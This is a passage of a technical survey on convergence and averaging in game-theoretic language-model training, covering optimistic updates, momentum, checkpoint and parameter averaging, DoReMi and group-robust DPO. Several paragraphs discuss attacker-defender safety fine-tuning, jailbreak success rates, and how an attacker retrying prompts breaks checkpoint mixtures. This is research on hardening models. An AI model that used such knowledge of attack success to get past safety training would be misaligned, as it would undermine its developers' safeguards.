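During the burn-in, the policy may settle close to an equilibrium among the responses it currently uses while a better response still has a tiny probability. That response's log-probability then grows by roughly $\eta$ times its advantage per step. If its probability starts at $e^{-150}$, which is plausible for a specific 100-token answer, and it has a 70% win rate (an advantage of 0.2), it needs about 1,500 steps at $\eta = 0.5$ to become likely. Until then, little seems to change, and a developer could easily think the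 run is finished.

This result is compatible with the exponential slowness that Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove, even though the constants of Chen and colleagues are only polynomial in the smallest equilibrium probability. The slow games have an equilibrium whose smallest probability is $\delta = 1/T$, and the lower bound covers only the first $T$ rounds, well within the burn-in that Chen and colleagues allow. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) have since proved geometric convergence for both optimistic and extragradient updates in all two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. They also do not assume that the equilibrium is unique, and their result holds for several penalty functions besides entropy, though the rate again depends on the game.

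Polynomial constants can still be very large. With $A$ responses, the smallest equilibrium probability is at most $1/A$, so the burn-in bound grows at least like $A^8$ when the other constants stay fixed. Doubling the number of responses multiplies the bound by 256 or more. The guaranteed rate after the burn-in is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability. For 1,000 equally likely responses, that cube is one billionth. Chen and colleagues believe neither bound is tight.

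A bigger problem for language models is that the condition fails for the full response space. If an equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, every response must win exactly half its comparisons against that equilibrium. But nearly all of the $10^{500}$ strings of 100 tokens are gibberish, which does not win half its comparisons against a good policy.

Restricting the game to sensible responses doesn't necessarily give it a full-support equilibrium. Suppose we draw the margins between responses at random, each as likely to favor one side as the other. With an even number of responses, the probability of a full-support equilibrium is zero, because the preference matrix, minus one half in each entry, is almost surely invertible. For an odd number $n$, the probability is $2^{-(n-1)}$, which is one in four for three responses and one in 1,024 for eleven. Real preferences aren't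 random, but their structure makes full support less likely, since some answers are better than others. If the equilibrium is unique, the older theorem of Wei and colleagues still gives convergence when some responses have zero probability at equilibrium, but with the exponentially bad constants.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on games with 10 responses, and on games with 100 responses and a neural-network policy. They built most of these games by choosing a random policy and making it an equilibrium, so the condition usually held by construction. On the 10-response games, optimistic multiplicative weights converged geometrically every time, while the methods with a penalty of 0.001 leveled off at a gap determined by the penalty. Optimistic multiplicative weights also did best with the neural network. MPO and two other methods that solve an inner problem at each step failed to converge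 with 10 inner steps, despite an extensive search over settings, and took 3 to 10 times as long to run. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method on a language model.

### Momentum and Adam

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that combines momentum with a rescaling of each gradient. Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous move to the next one:

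$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta F(z_t) + \beta(z_t - z_{t-1}).$$

In ordinary minimization, momentum smooths out noise and speeds up progress along shallow directions. In a rotating game it is harmful, because the previous move followed the tangent at an earlier point on the circle, and that direction points partly outward from the current position. Optimistic updates have the opposite effect because they give the old gradient a negative weight.

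For small steps, simultaneous updates with momentum multiply the squared distance on $xy$ by about

$$1 + \eta^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{(1-\beta)^3}.$$

With the usual $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient eventually moves the players ten times as far as it would without momentum, so a fair comparison uses $\eta = 0.01$ with momentum and $\eta = 0.1$ without. The exact growth per turn is then a factor of about 19 with momentum and 1.37 without.

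Negative momentum only slows the growth when both players update at once, but it can reverse it when they alternate. With alternating updates, the factor for small steps is roughly $1 + 2\beta\eta^2/(1-\beta)^3$, which is below 1 exactly when $\beta$ is negative. Gidel and colleagues reported this pattern in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*. At $\beta = -0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each full rotation around the equilibrium brings the players about 13% closer to it, half of what extragradient achieves.

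Adam also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. An idealized version on $xy$ moves the players a fixed length $s$ along the tangent, whatever their distance from equilibrium. By Pythagoras, the squared distance then grows by $s^2$ per step. A thousand steps of length 0.1 take the players from a distance of 1 to about 3.3, compared with 145 for unscaled steps. Rescaling therefore slows the divergence over this run, but it doesn't produce convergence. Close to equilibrium, the players move away faster than they would with unscaled steps, because the steps no longer shrink with the gradient.

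Fine-tuning often decays the learning rate to zero, which stops the outward drift without moving the players toward an equilibrium. A training curve that is flat at the end of such a schedule is therefore not evidence that they reached one.

There is little direct evidence on adaptive step sizes. Cai and colleagues ran optimistic multiplicative weights on their hard game with step sizes that shrink as in Adagrad, a forerunner of Adam. The players still cycled, in smaller loops that each took more steps to complete. Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing the step size can't prevent the stall, because slower players stay trapped for longer. None of the convergence theorems above covers Adam, so a developer who passes it an optimistic or extragradient gradient has no guarantee that the correction will still work once Adam adds momentum.

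### Noisy gradients and sampled payoffs

So far the players have known their gradients exactly. Suppose instead that each gradient on $xy$ carries independent noise with variance $s^2$ in each coordinate. The expected squared distance under extragradient then settles at

$$2s^2\,\frac{1+\eta^2}{1-\eta^2},$$

which for small steps is about $2s^2$ whatever the step size. The inward pull and the accumulated noise are both of order $\eta^2$, so they shrink together, and lowering the learning rate only makes the players take longer to reach the same floor. With a penalty the inward pull is of order $\eta\tau$, and the floor falls to about $\eta s^2/\tau$ once $\eta$ is much smaller than $\tau$. Small steps then do help. For a noisy learner, the penalty is a more dependable source of damping than the look-ahead, at the price of its bias.

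The bound in the EGPO theorem has a similar floor. Noise with variance parameter $\sigma^2$ in the estimated win rates doesn't change the geometric convergence rate, but it adds $4\sigma^2\ln(3|\mathcal{Y}|)/\tau$ to the bound on the KL divergence, a term that doesn't depend on the step size. A single win-or-lose judgment has $\sigma^2$ of at most 1/4. At that maximum, with 1,000 responses and $\tau = 0.1$, the floor is about 80, even though a uniform starting policy is at most 6.9 from the equilibrium. Lowering the floor to 0.1 takes about 800 judgments per response at every step. The bound is surely pessimistic, but it suggests collecting more judgments per update before tuning the learning rate.

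Learning is even slower when each player sees only the payoff of the move it made and knows nothing about its opponent. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proven rates for matrix games under these conditions. The last iterate's guaranteed gap after $T$ rounds was of order $T^{-1/8}$ in 2023 and $T^{-1/5}$ in 2025, and no method can do better than $T^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes $10^8$ rounds at the first rate, $10^5$ at the second and 1,000 at the limit.

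Their own method reaches $T^{-1/4}$ for more general sets of strategies, but it assumes that a player observes the exact expected payoff of its mix, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The player stays close to the running average. It uses that average in half the rounds of each phase and mixes in a little random exploration in the other half. It then scales up the difference between the two payoffs to estimate the gradient. Phase $t$ lasts about $t^3$ rounds, so $T$ rounds contain about $T^{1/4}$ phases, and the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of phases.

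Self-play on preferences is an easier problem than the one Maiti and colleagues study, because the developer controls both copies of the model, sees both responses and can ask the judge for as many comparisons as the budget allows. An attacker and a defender that each learn only from the score of one sampled exchange are much closer to that setting, though their developer could also share information between them.

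## What can be averaged in a language model

Optimistic and extragradient updates change the training rule so that the last iterate converges. A developer could instead keep a plain rule and deploy the average of the iterates. There is only one obvious way to average tables of probabilities, but there are three for language models, and the resulting averages can behave very differently.

### Checkpoints, tokens and parameters

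A mixture draws one saved checkpoint at random at the start of each conversation and uses it throughout. The probability of a complete response is then the average of the checkpoints' probabilities,

$$\bar\pi(y\mid x) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_t(y\mid x),$$

and the expected payoff against any opponent is the average of the checkpoints' payoffs. This is the average that the regret theorem covers.

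Token averaging runs several checkpoints side by side and averages their next-token probabilities. Suppose one checkpoint always writes "take aspirin" and another always writes "avoid ibuprofen", and each would write its usual second word after any first word. A mixture gives each of these answers half the time. Token averaging also produces "take ibuprofen" and "avoid aspirin", so each of the four answers appears a quarter of the time. To recover the mixture exactly, the average must weight each checkpoint by the probability it gave to the text so far, so that after "take" the first checkpoint gets all the weight.

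Nash-MD has a similar problem. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, which cannot be sampled by picking one of the two models at random. Munos and colleagues therefore combine the two models' scores one token at a time. This produces a different distribution from the mixture in their theorem, and they leave the size of the difference to future work.

Parameter averaging takes the mean of the weights and runs a single model. To see what can go wrong, take a policy for matching pennies with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that shows heads with probability $\sigma(ab)$:

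| Checkpoint 1 $(a,b)$ | Checkpoint 2 $(a,b)$ | Heads, checkpoint 1 | Heads, checkpoint 2 | Heads, mixture | Heads, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (4, −1) | 98% | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| (2, 0.5) | (2.2, 0.4) | 73% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

In the first row, no adversary can exploit the mixture, but an adversary that always shows tails takes 0.95 pennies a round from the averaged network. In the second row, averaging two checkpoints that behave identically gives a network that picks heads or tails with equal probability. Larger networks have many such symmetries. As *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) notes, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function, so averaging may work only when the networks lie in the same region of weight space, as they do in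 the last row.

For nearby checkpoints, the two averages agree to first order:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_{\theta_t}(y) \approx \pi_{\bar\theta}(y) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2\pi_{\bar\theta}(y)\,\Sigma\big),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of the weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The linear terms cancel, and doubling the spread of the checkpoints roughly quadruples the error. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024), which merges populations of game-playing policies, takes this approximation as an assumption for policies with similar weights. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run are good candidates because they share a starting point. But to cancel a cycle, the average has to include checkpoints from opposite sides of it, which is where the approximation is likely to be worst.

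### When the loss is convex in the parameters

If the policy's loss $F(\theta,a)$ is convex in its weights, Jensen's inequality gives

$$F(\bar\theta,a) \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T F(\theta_t,a)$$

for every choice $a$ of the adversary. The regret proof used the same step for averages of strategies, so its bound carries over to a single model with averaged weights.

This covers DPO when training adjusts only a final linear layer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that GR-DPO has an equilibrium in this case. The loss on a pair is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ in favor of the preferred response is linear in the weights. If two checkpoints have margins of −1 and 3, their losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. The model with their averaged weights has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

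A linear layer doesn't guarantee the inequality if the payoff is an expected reward or win rate, because the softmax makes that payoff non-convex in the weights. With more than one trainable layer, the inequality can fail even for the DPO loss. For example, if $ab$ is the margin in the second row of the table, both checkpoints have a loss of 0.02, but the averaged checkpoint has a loss of 0.69.

### Storage and serving

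For an 8-billion-parameter model, the costs of deployment are roughly as follows:

| Deployed model | Storage | Model evaluations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | 16 GB | 1 |
| Mixture of four checkpoints | 64 GB | 1 |
| Token average of four checkpoints | 64 GB | 4 |
| Parameter average | 16 GB | 1 |

Keeping a moving average of the parameters requires storing one extra copy of the weights during training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges models from successive rounds of DPO and lists as an advantage that merging does not change the compute needed for inference.

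Mixtures need much less memory when their checkpoints are stored as small adapters. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Switching the correction off recovers the reference policy, so the reference takes no extra memory. Many checkpoints could share one base model in the same way. An adapter with 40 million parameters takes 80 megabytes, so a thousand of them would need 80 gigabytes, instead of 16 terabytes for full checkpoints.

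A mixture may not need many checkpoints if they are well spaced. In the multiplicative-weights run on matching pennies, averaging the strategies from all 19 rounds gave a gap of 0.20. Mixing only those from rounds 5, 9, 14 and 19 gave about 0.12, because those four are spread around one cycle. Choosing them requires knowing how long the cycle is.

Mixtures are also weak against an attacker who can retry. If a prompt breaks one of four equally likely checkpoints, it works in 25% of conversations. That may be acceptable in a game with a single draw, but someone who tries it in ten conversations succeeds at least once 94% of the time.

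### Training against the past

Players can also use averages during training. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' averages converge to equilibrium, but their current play does not. *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* points out that a fictitious player's output is deterministic at any time, so it never plays the optimal mix.

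In matching pennies, suppose both players start with heads, then best-respond to the opponent's past moves, keeping their previous move when the history is tied. The policy plays heads for 3 rounds, tails for 10, heads for 18 and tails for 26. After these 57 rounds, the average pair has a gap of 0.28, while the current pair still has the maximum gap of 2. Multiplicative weights is a softer version of this best-response rule. It adds up past payoffs, which is equivalent to scoring each option against the opponent's average with a KL penalty toward the starting policy that fades as $1/(\eta t)$ after $t$ rounds.

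A policy that trains on stored attacks therefore responds to the attacker's average, but the policy itself is not averaged. In matching pennies, if the attacker's average is an even mix, always showing heads is a best response, yet that policy loses every round to an attacker that shows tails.

A fixed KL penalty helps because it leaves only one best response. If the penalty has strength $\tau$ and pulls toward an even mix, and the adversary's average chance of heads is $q$, the policy's best log-odds of heads are $2(2q-1)/\tau$. At $q = 0.5$ the policy is even. If the stored history is slightly off, with $q = 0.55$, the policy shows heads 55% of the time when $\tau = 1$ and 88% when $\tau = 0.1$. A weak penalty makes the deployed policy very sensitive to which attacks are stored.

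Developers can store either old models or old samples. To build an opponent population, they freeze old policies and train each new player against a mix of them. *GPT-Red* (2026) uses a related design, but trains its attacker against several current defenders at once. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) freezes its earlier policies and trains a selector network to choose among them at every decision, which also keeps old skills from being overwritten. Stored samples take up much less space than stored models. Methods such as RARO, which trains a reward model against the policy, store the policy's old responses and replay them.

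Old samples can also turn a mixture into a single model. Fictitious self-play, as *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) describes it, stores data from past strategies and fits their average by supervised learning. The neural version, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers, draws past moves uniformly from a buffer and minimizes cross-entropy. For a language model, the ideal solution to the corresponding problem,

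$$\min_{\pi}\; -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

is exactly the mixture $\bar\pi$. This is ordinary fine-tuning on responses saved throughout the run, so it avoids both the storage of many models and the non-linearity of their weights. The price is an extra round of training and whatever error remains in the fit.

### Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-EMA, an approximation of fictitious play that uses fewer computing resources. The opponent is a model whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters. They acknowledge that this model may not match a mixture of the past policies, but cite earlier deep-learning work suggesting that it could be a reasonable first-order approximation.

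They used the same summarization setup as for Nash-MD, with averaging factors of 0.999 and 0.9995, which correspond to windows of about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. For each run, they evaluated both the last iterate and the averaged model:

| Win rate, as judged by PaLM 2 Large | Factor 0.999 | Factor 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| Average against last iterate | 48.0% | 65.9% |
| Last iterate against RLHF | 46.8% | 32.0% |
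| Average against RLHF | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| Last iterate against the best Nash-MD model | 39.1% | 27.0% |
| Average against the best Nash-MD model | 40.0% | 44.7% |

The margin of error is again about 2.3 points. With the longer window, the averaged model is clearly better than the last iterate, as one would expect if training had averaged only the opponent's side. With the shorter window, the two don't measurably differ. All four models lose to the best Nash-MD model. Munos and colleagues suggest that the parameter average may be a poor approximation to the mixture here, but the results can't separate that explanation from others because the experiment included neither a true mixture nor an averaged RLHF model.

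### DoReMi and the average of the adversary

Averaging is much easier when the adversary controls only a few numbers. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used this to choose the proportions of web pages, books, code and other domains in pre-training data. They first train a small reference model, then train a small proxy model against an adversary that controls the domain weights $\alpha$:

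$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\mathrm{ref})\big].$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the average loss per token on domain $i$. At each step, the adversary sets negative token-level excess losses to zero and multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of its resulting excess loss. It then rescales the weights and mixes in a little of the uniform distribution. After the last step, Xie and colleagues discard the proxy model, keep the average of $\alpha$ over all steps, and train a large model on data in those proportions.

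The payoff is linear in the adversary's proportions $\alpha$, so averaging them avoids the problems of averaging networks. Training the large model on the fixed average is then ordinary minimization, without an adapting adversary to cause cycling. In the convex theory, if the average is an equilibrium strategy and the best response to it is unique, that response is the equilibrium model.

On a dataset with 22 domains, a 280-million-parameter proxy set the domain proportions for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 points over a baseline trained with the default proportions, and the large model reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Because the baseline used default proportions, the comparison doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. A 1-billion-parameter proxy put the most extra weight on a different domain, which Xie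 and colleagues take as a sign of several local optima.

Later work has kept DoReMi's averaging, but newer methods often don't use a game. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describes DoReMi's mixture as a time average and compares it with a method that selects individual samples. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that noisy domain losses can make DoReMi's learned weights oscillate substantially. This oscillation has a different cause from the rotation in matching pennies. Of the newer methods that *CausalMix* (2026) describes, RegMix and DMO have no adversary. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and uses regression to predict the best mixture, while DMO models the validation loss directly. Another method, ODM, uses a bandit algorithm to adjust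 the proportions during training.

### Playing the average throughout training

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, show how to turn a method whose average converges into one whose last iterate converges. Each player runs the original method internally but plays the running average of the strategies it produces. But the original method needs the payoffs against the opponent's internal strategy, which the opponent never plays.

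If payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can work them out. Let $\bar u_t$ be the payoffs observed in round $t$ and $u_t$ those the original method needs. Then

$$u_t = t\,\bar u_t - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} u_k.$$

Here is the calculation for an adversary in matching pennies whose internal moves are heads, tails, tails, heads:

| Round | Internal move | Chance of heads actually played | Policy's payoff for heads | Recovered payoff |
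|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | tails | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | tails | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| 4 | heads | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is what the policy would have earned against the internal moves. The original method therefore runs exactly as before, even though the players play only the averages of its moves. With optimistic multiplicative weights, current play then has the same $1/T$ rate as the average in every round, without anyone having to choose the length of the run in advance.

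The proof requires payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy and in the opponents' joint strategy. Preference games meet this condition when strategies are response probabilities, but not when they are network weights, and a KL penalty breaks the condition as stated. The proof also requires all players to follow the procedure. The formula amplifies noise because it multiplies the observed payoff by $t$. After 1,000 rounds, independent errors of 0.001 in the observed payoffs become errors of about 1.4, more than the largest payoff in matching pennies. When players see only the payoffs of their own sampled moves, Cai and colleagues therefore hold the $t$-th average fixed for a number of rounds proportional to $t^4$, which gives the $T^{-1/5}$ rate.

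A developer who deploys only the final model gains little from this reduction. Cai and colleagues note that anyone who needs a good strategy only at the end can run an ordinary no-regret method and output its average in the last round. Both approaches require a single model that represents the average, but the reduction requires one at every step.

### Evidence from adversarial fine-tuning

The largest reported benefit of averaging comes from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. Moving averages of both models generate the training prompts and responses, and the method returns the averaged models at the end. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, generating with the latest models instead raised the success rate of fixed attacks from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak.

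The effect is large, but equilibrium averaging probably doesn't cause it. With an averaging constant of 0.95, the moving average reaches back about 20 steps at most, in runs of up to 1,000, so it could cancel only very short cycles. The ablation also changes the data that both models train on, so it doesn't compare the average and the last iterate of one run. And the game isn't zero-sum, so the regret theorem wouldn't apply directly. The paper's explanation is that averaging smooths the updates and keeps the models from overfitting to recent changes.

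A cleaner comparison comes from outside language models. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent for a strategy game and, every 1,000 iterations, plays an average of its parameters over roughly the last 1,000 iterations against the last iterate. From iteration 4,000 onward, the averaged agent won the comparison at every checkpoint in all three large runs, with a mean lead of 65 Elo points, or about a 59% expected score. By iteration 39,000 the lead had shrunk to 32 points. The paper suggests that averaging both smooths abrupt changes and retains skills against opponents that no longer appear in self-play, but leaves open which matters more.

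Parameter averaging also helps slightly in ordinary preference tuning, where there is no opponent. In *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025), the best merged checkpoint scored about 1% better than the final checkpoint on alignment benchmarks. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages models trained on different rewards, suggests that reduced variance explains part of such gains.

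None of these experiments trains a fresh attacker against both the last iterate and an average over a full cycle, so none can show whether averaging helps by approximating an equilibrium or by reducing noise. Many methods don't average. Liu and colleagues return the last policy from their attacker-defender training. *S-SPPO* (2026), a self-play method, in each round carries forward the checkpoint with the highest average win rate. This can avoid an unusually bad checkpoint, but it doesn't help if every checkpoint in the cycle is equally exploitable.

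## Reweighting groups by their losses

The adversary in GR-DPO has only one weight for each group of labelers. Developers can log these weights at every step, which makes GR-DPO the easiest of the adversarial methods to check for cycling. It is based on group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimize its loss on the group where it performs worst.

### GR-DPO line by line

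Ramesh and colleagues start from $N$ comparisons, of which group $g$ supplies $N_g$. Each step of their algorithm has four parts:

1. Draw a group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, then one comparison from that group, and compute its DPO loss $\ell$.
2. Raise the group's weight: $\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp(\eta_\alpha N\ell/N_g)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a policy step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, \frac{N}{N_g}\,\alpha_g \nabla_\theta \ell$, using the new weight, and project $\theta$ back into the allowed set if necessary.

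The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often. On average, a step adds $\eta_\alpha$ times each group's loss to the log of that group's weight before renormalization, so the update is multiplicative weights with noisy losses.

The noise can be large. At the start of training, every comparison has a DPO loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Ramesh and colleagues used $\eta_\alpha = 0.5$ in their synthetic tests. With that value and two groups of equal size, a single draw from the first group raises its weight from 50% to 67%, even though both groups have the same loss.

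Their Proposition 3 assumes that the loss is non-negative, convex, bounded by $B_\ell$ and Lipschitz (its slope never exceeds $B_\nabla$), and that the parameters stay in a convex set of radius $B_\Theta$. After $T$ steps, the model with the average parameters $\bar\theta$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\bar\theta)\big] - \min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta) = O(T^{-1/2}).$$

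The DPO loss meets these conditions when training adjusts only a final linear layer and the reference policy is uniform. The proof gives the explicit bound

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2\ln K\big)}$$

for $K$ groups. Take the five groups of their survey experiment, the smallest of which holds about an eighth of the data, and suppose that no margin can exceed 1. Getting the bound down to 0.1 takes about 790,000 steps, or some 390 passes through the training data. Drawing all groups equally often has a bound that is no worse, but Ramesh and colleagues found proportional sampling more stable numerically.

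The pseudocode returns $\theta^{(T)}$, the parameters from the last step, so the theorem does not cover the model the algorithm produces. For group DRO in general, *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) also proves a bound for the average parameters and average weights, which holds with high probability. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples from the smallest group, and rescaling the groups' losses tightens the bound for groups with more data. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) seeks faster rates for problems where a small set of groups always has clearly higher losses than the rest.

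### Two groups that disagree

The last iterate is easier to study in a model with a single parameter. Let the two groups have losses

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = c\theta^2 - 2\theta, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = c\theta^2 + 2\theta.$$

Group 1 would like $\theta = 1/c$ and group 2 would like $\theta = -1/c$. The equilibrium is $\theta = 0$ with equal weights. Write $u$ for the logarithm of group 1's weight divided by group 2's. If both players use step size $\eta$ and update at the same time, then near equilibrium

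$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-2c\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta u_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = u_t - 4\eta\theta_t.$$

For $c$ below 2, the players rotate around the equilibrium, and each step multiplies their squared distance from it, measured in suitable coordinates, by $1 - 2c\eta + 4\eta^2$. They therefore spiral inward only if $\eta < c/2$. The curvature $c$ damps the rotation as a penalty on the policy would, but it is already part of the loss and doesn't move the equilibrium. With $c = \eta = 0.1$, the damping is too weak, and each turn of about 32 steps takes the players 37% further from equilibrium.

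GR-DPO updates the weight first and uses the new value in its policy step. That changes the factor to $1-2c\eta$, which is below 1 for any positive curvature. With the same values of $c$ and $\eta$, the players get 27% closer to the equilibrium each turn. The condition $\eta < c/2$ applies only to an implementation that updates simultaneously, computing both updates from the old values. With separate step sizes, that condition becomes $\eta_\alpha < c/2$, which limits the adversary's step size but not the policy's learning rate.

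Sampling prevents complete convergence at a fixed step size. Even at equilibrium, each sampled comparison moves $\theta$ by $2\eta$ toward its own group, so $\theta$ keeps fluctuating around zero.

The curvature of the DPO loss $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ varies with $z$. Suppose the groups' losses are $\ell(m+\theta)$ and $\ell(m-\theta)$, so that both groups' comparisons have margin $m$ at the compromise $\theta = 0$. If $m = 0$, the groups disagree about the same pair of responses. If $m$ is negative, the compromise ranks the responses in both groups' comparisons in the wrong order.

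| Margin $m$ at the compromise | Slope of the loss | Curvature | Largest stable $\eta_\alpha$, simultaneous updates | Closer to equilibrium per turn, small equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 20 | 97% |

The logistic loss has little curvature at either extreme. When the policy satisfies both groups, the slope also vanishes, so the players hardly affect each other and both move slowly. When it fails both groups, the loss is close to a straight line with slope 1, so the players affect each other strongly and little damps the rotation. Cycling is thus most likely when a compromise leaves several groups badly served. This is only an illustration, with one parameter and exact losses.

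Ramesh and colleagues also propose blending the worst-group loss, weighted by $\chi$, with the ordinary average loss. In the quadratic example, the factor for simultaneous updates becomes $1-2c\eta+4\chi^2\eta^2$, so halving $\chi$ quadruples the largest stable step. However, the resulting policy protects the worst group less.

### When the weights should settle

If one group always has the highest loss, the equilibrium puts all the weight on it, and there is no interior equilibrium to circle. Suppose group 1's comparisons are harder, which adds a constant $d$ to its loss. Once $d$ is at least $4/c$, group 1 has the highest loss even when the policy is at $1/c$, where that loss is minimized. The adversary then moves all the weight to group 1, the policy moves to $1/c$, and both stop.

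The conflict also disappears if the prompt identifies which group is asking. The policy can then learn $\theta_1 = 1/c$ for one group and $\theta_2 = -1/c$ for the other, which is its best response to any weights. The weights affect only how fast it learns each answer. Groups that share one network may still compete for its capacity.

### The tests of GR-DPO and GR-IPO

In synthetic tests, Ramesh and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 300 comparisons from two groups, with eight possible responses and 20 random seeds. They also tested GR-IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with the squared loss $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is the log-probability margin relative to the reference policy. When the groups differed in both size and the kinds of responses they compared, the robust methods had a lower worst-group loss than DPO, IPO, and versions of them that weight each group by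 the inverse of its size. When only the sizes differed, inverse-size weighting did nearly as well as the robust methods.

In one variant, the two groups have the same features but different rewards, so there is a real conflict between them. GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error in this variant. When the groups also compared different kinds of responses, GR-IPO overfitted and had a higher reward error than plain IPO.

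These tests measure loss and reward error averaged over seeds, and the averaging would blur any swings that were out of phase. GR-IPO could hardly have cycled anyway, because in the synthetic version it solves for the best policy exactly at every step, so only the weights have dynamics of their own. With the policy solved exactly in the quadratic example, each step multiplies the adversary's distance from equilibrium by $1 - 2\eta_\alpha/c$. The adversary therefore either moves steadily toward equilibrium or overshoots it back and forth, without rotating around it.

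To test GR-IPO on a language model, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan) and treated the most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. Averaged over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than IPO. The test sets are small. China's has about 31 comparisons, so one answer changes its accuracy by three percentage points.

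Their plot of the group weights shows two countries gaining weight and three losing it. The two that gained were already the worst served before preference training began. This is the pattern one would expect without a cycle, and the experiment could hardly have produced a different one:

- Every prompt names the country, so the model can give each group its own answer.
- The step size for the weights was $5\times10^{-7}$. For two groups that disagree about one comparison under the squared loss, even simultaneous gradient updates spiral inward as long as $\eta_\alpha < 2\beta^2$. With $\beta = 0.01$ that limit is 0.0002, or 400 times the step they used.
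- The weights move slowly. The squared loss starts at 2,500, and if one group's loss stays 10% above another's, their weight ratio takes about 5,500 steps to double.
- Whenever the worst-group loss failed to improve for 4,000 iterations, the developers cut the learning rate tenfold and halved the weight step. Ramesh and colleagues credit this schedule with making training stable and convergent.

The experiment is good evidence that reweighting helps the worst-served countries. A test for cycling would have to remove the country names, use questions on which the countries disagree, and keep the step sizes fixed.

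### Always training for the worst group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more abrupt adversary. The algorithm first sorts labelers into groups and fits a reward model to each, alternating between the two tasks until the groups stop changing. In every round, it then finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and takes a KL-penalized reinforcement-learning step toward that group's reward. It returns the final policy.

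This adversary ignores past losses. GR-DPO's weights add them up, so a group with a long history of high loss keeps a high weight for a while after it has caught up, and that delay produces the rotation. Choosing the worst group afresh at each step amounts to ordinary descent on a single function, the worst group's loss. In the quadratic example, $\theta$ then steps back and forth across zero and never gets further than $2\eta$ from it. Smaller steps shrink this range, but they would only slow an undamped rotation.

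If a method always picks the group with the worst loss, a small error in noisy loss estimates can send the whole update to a different group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), reported that an earlier method of this kind was unstable in some settings. They instead updated the group weights gradually, using exponential updates, which they considered important for stability and for proving convergence. GR-DPO keeps these gradual updates. A developer therefore has to balance the noise sensitivity of abrupt switching against the delay of gradual updates, which can make the players rotate.

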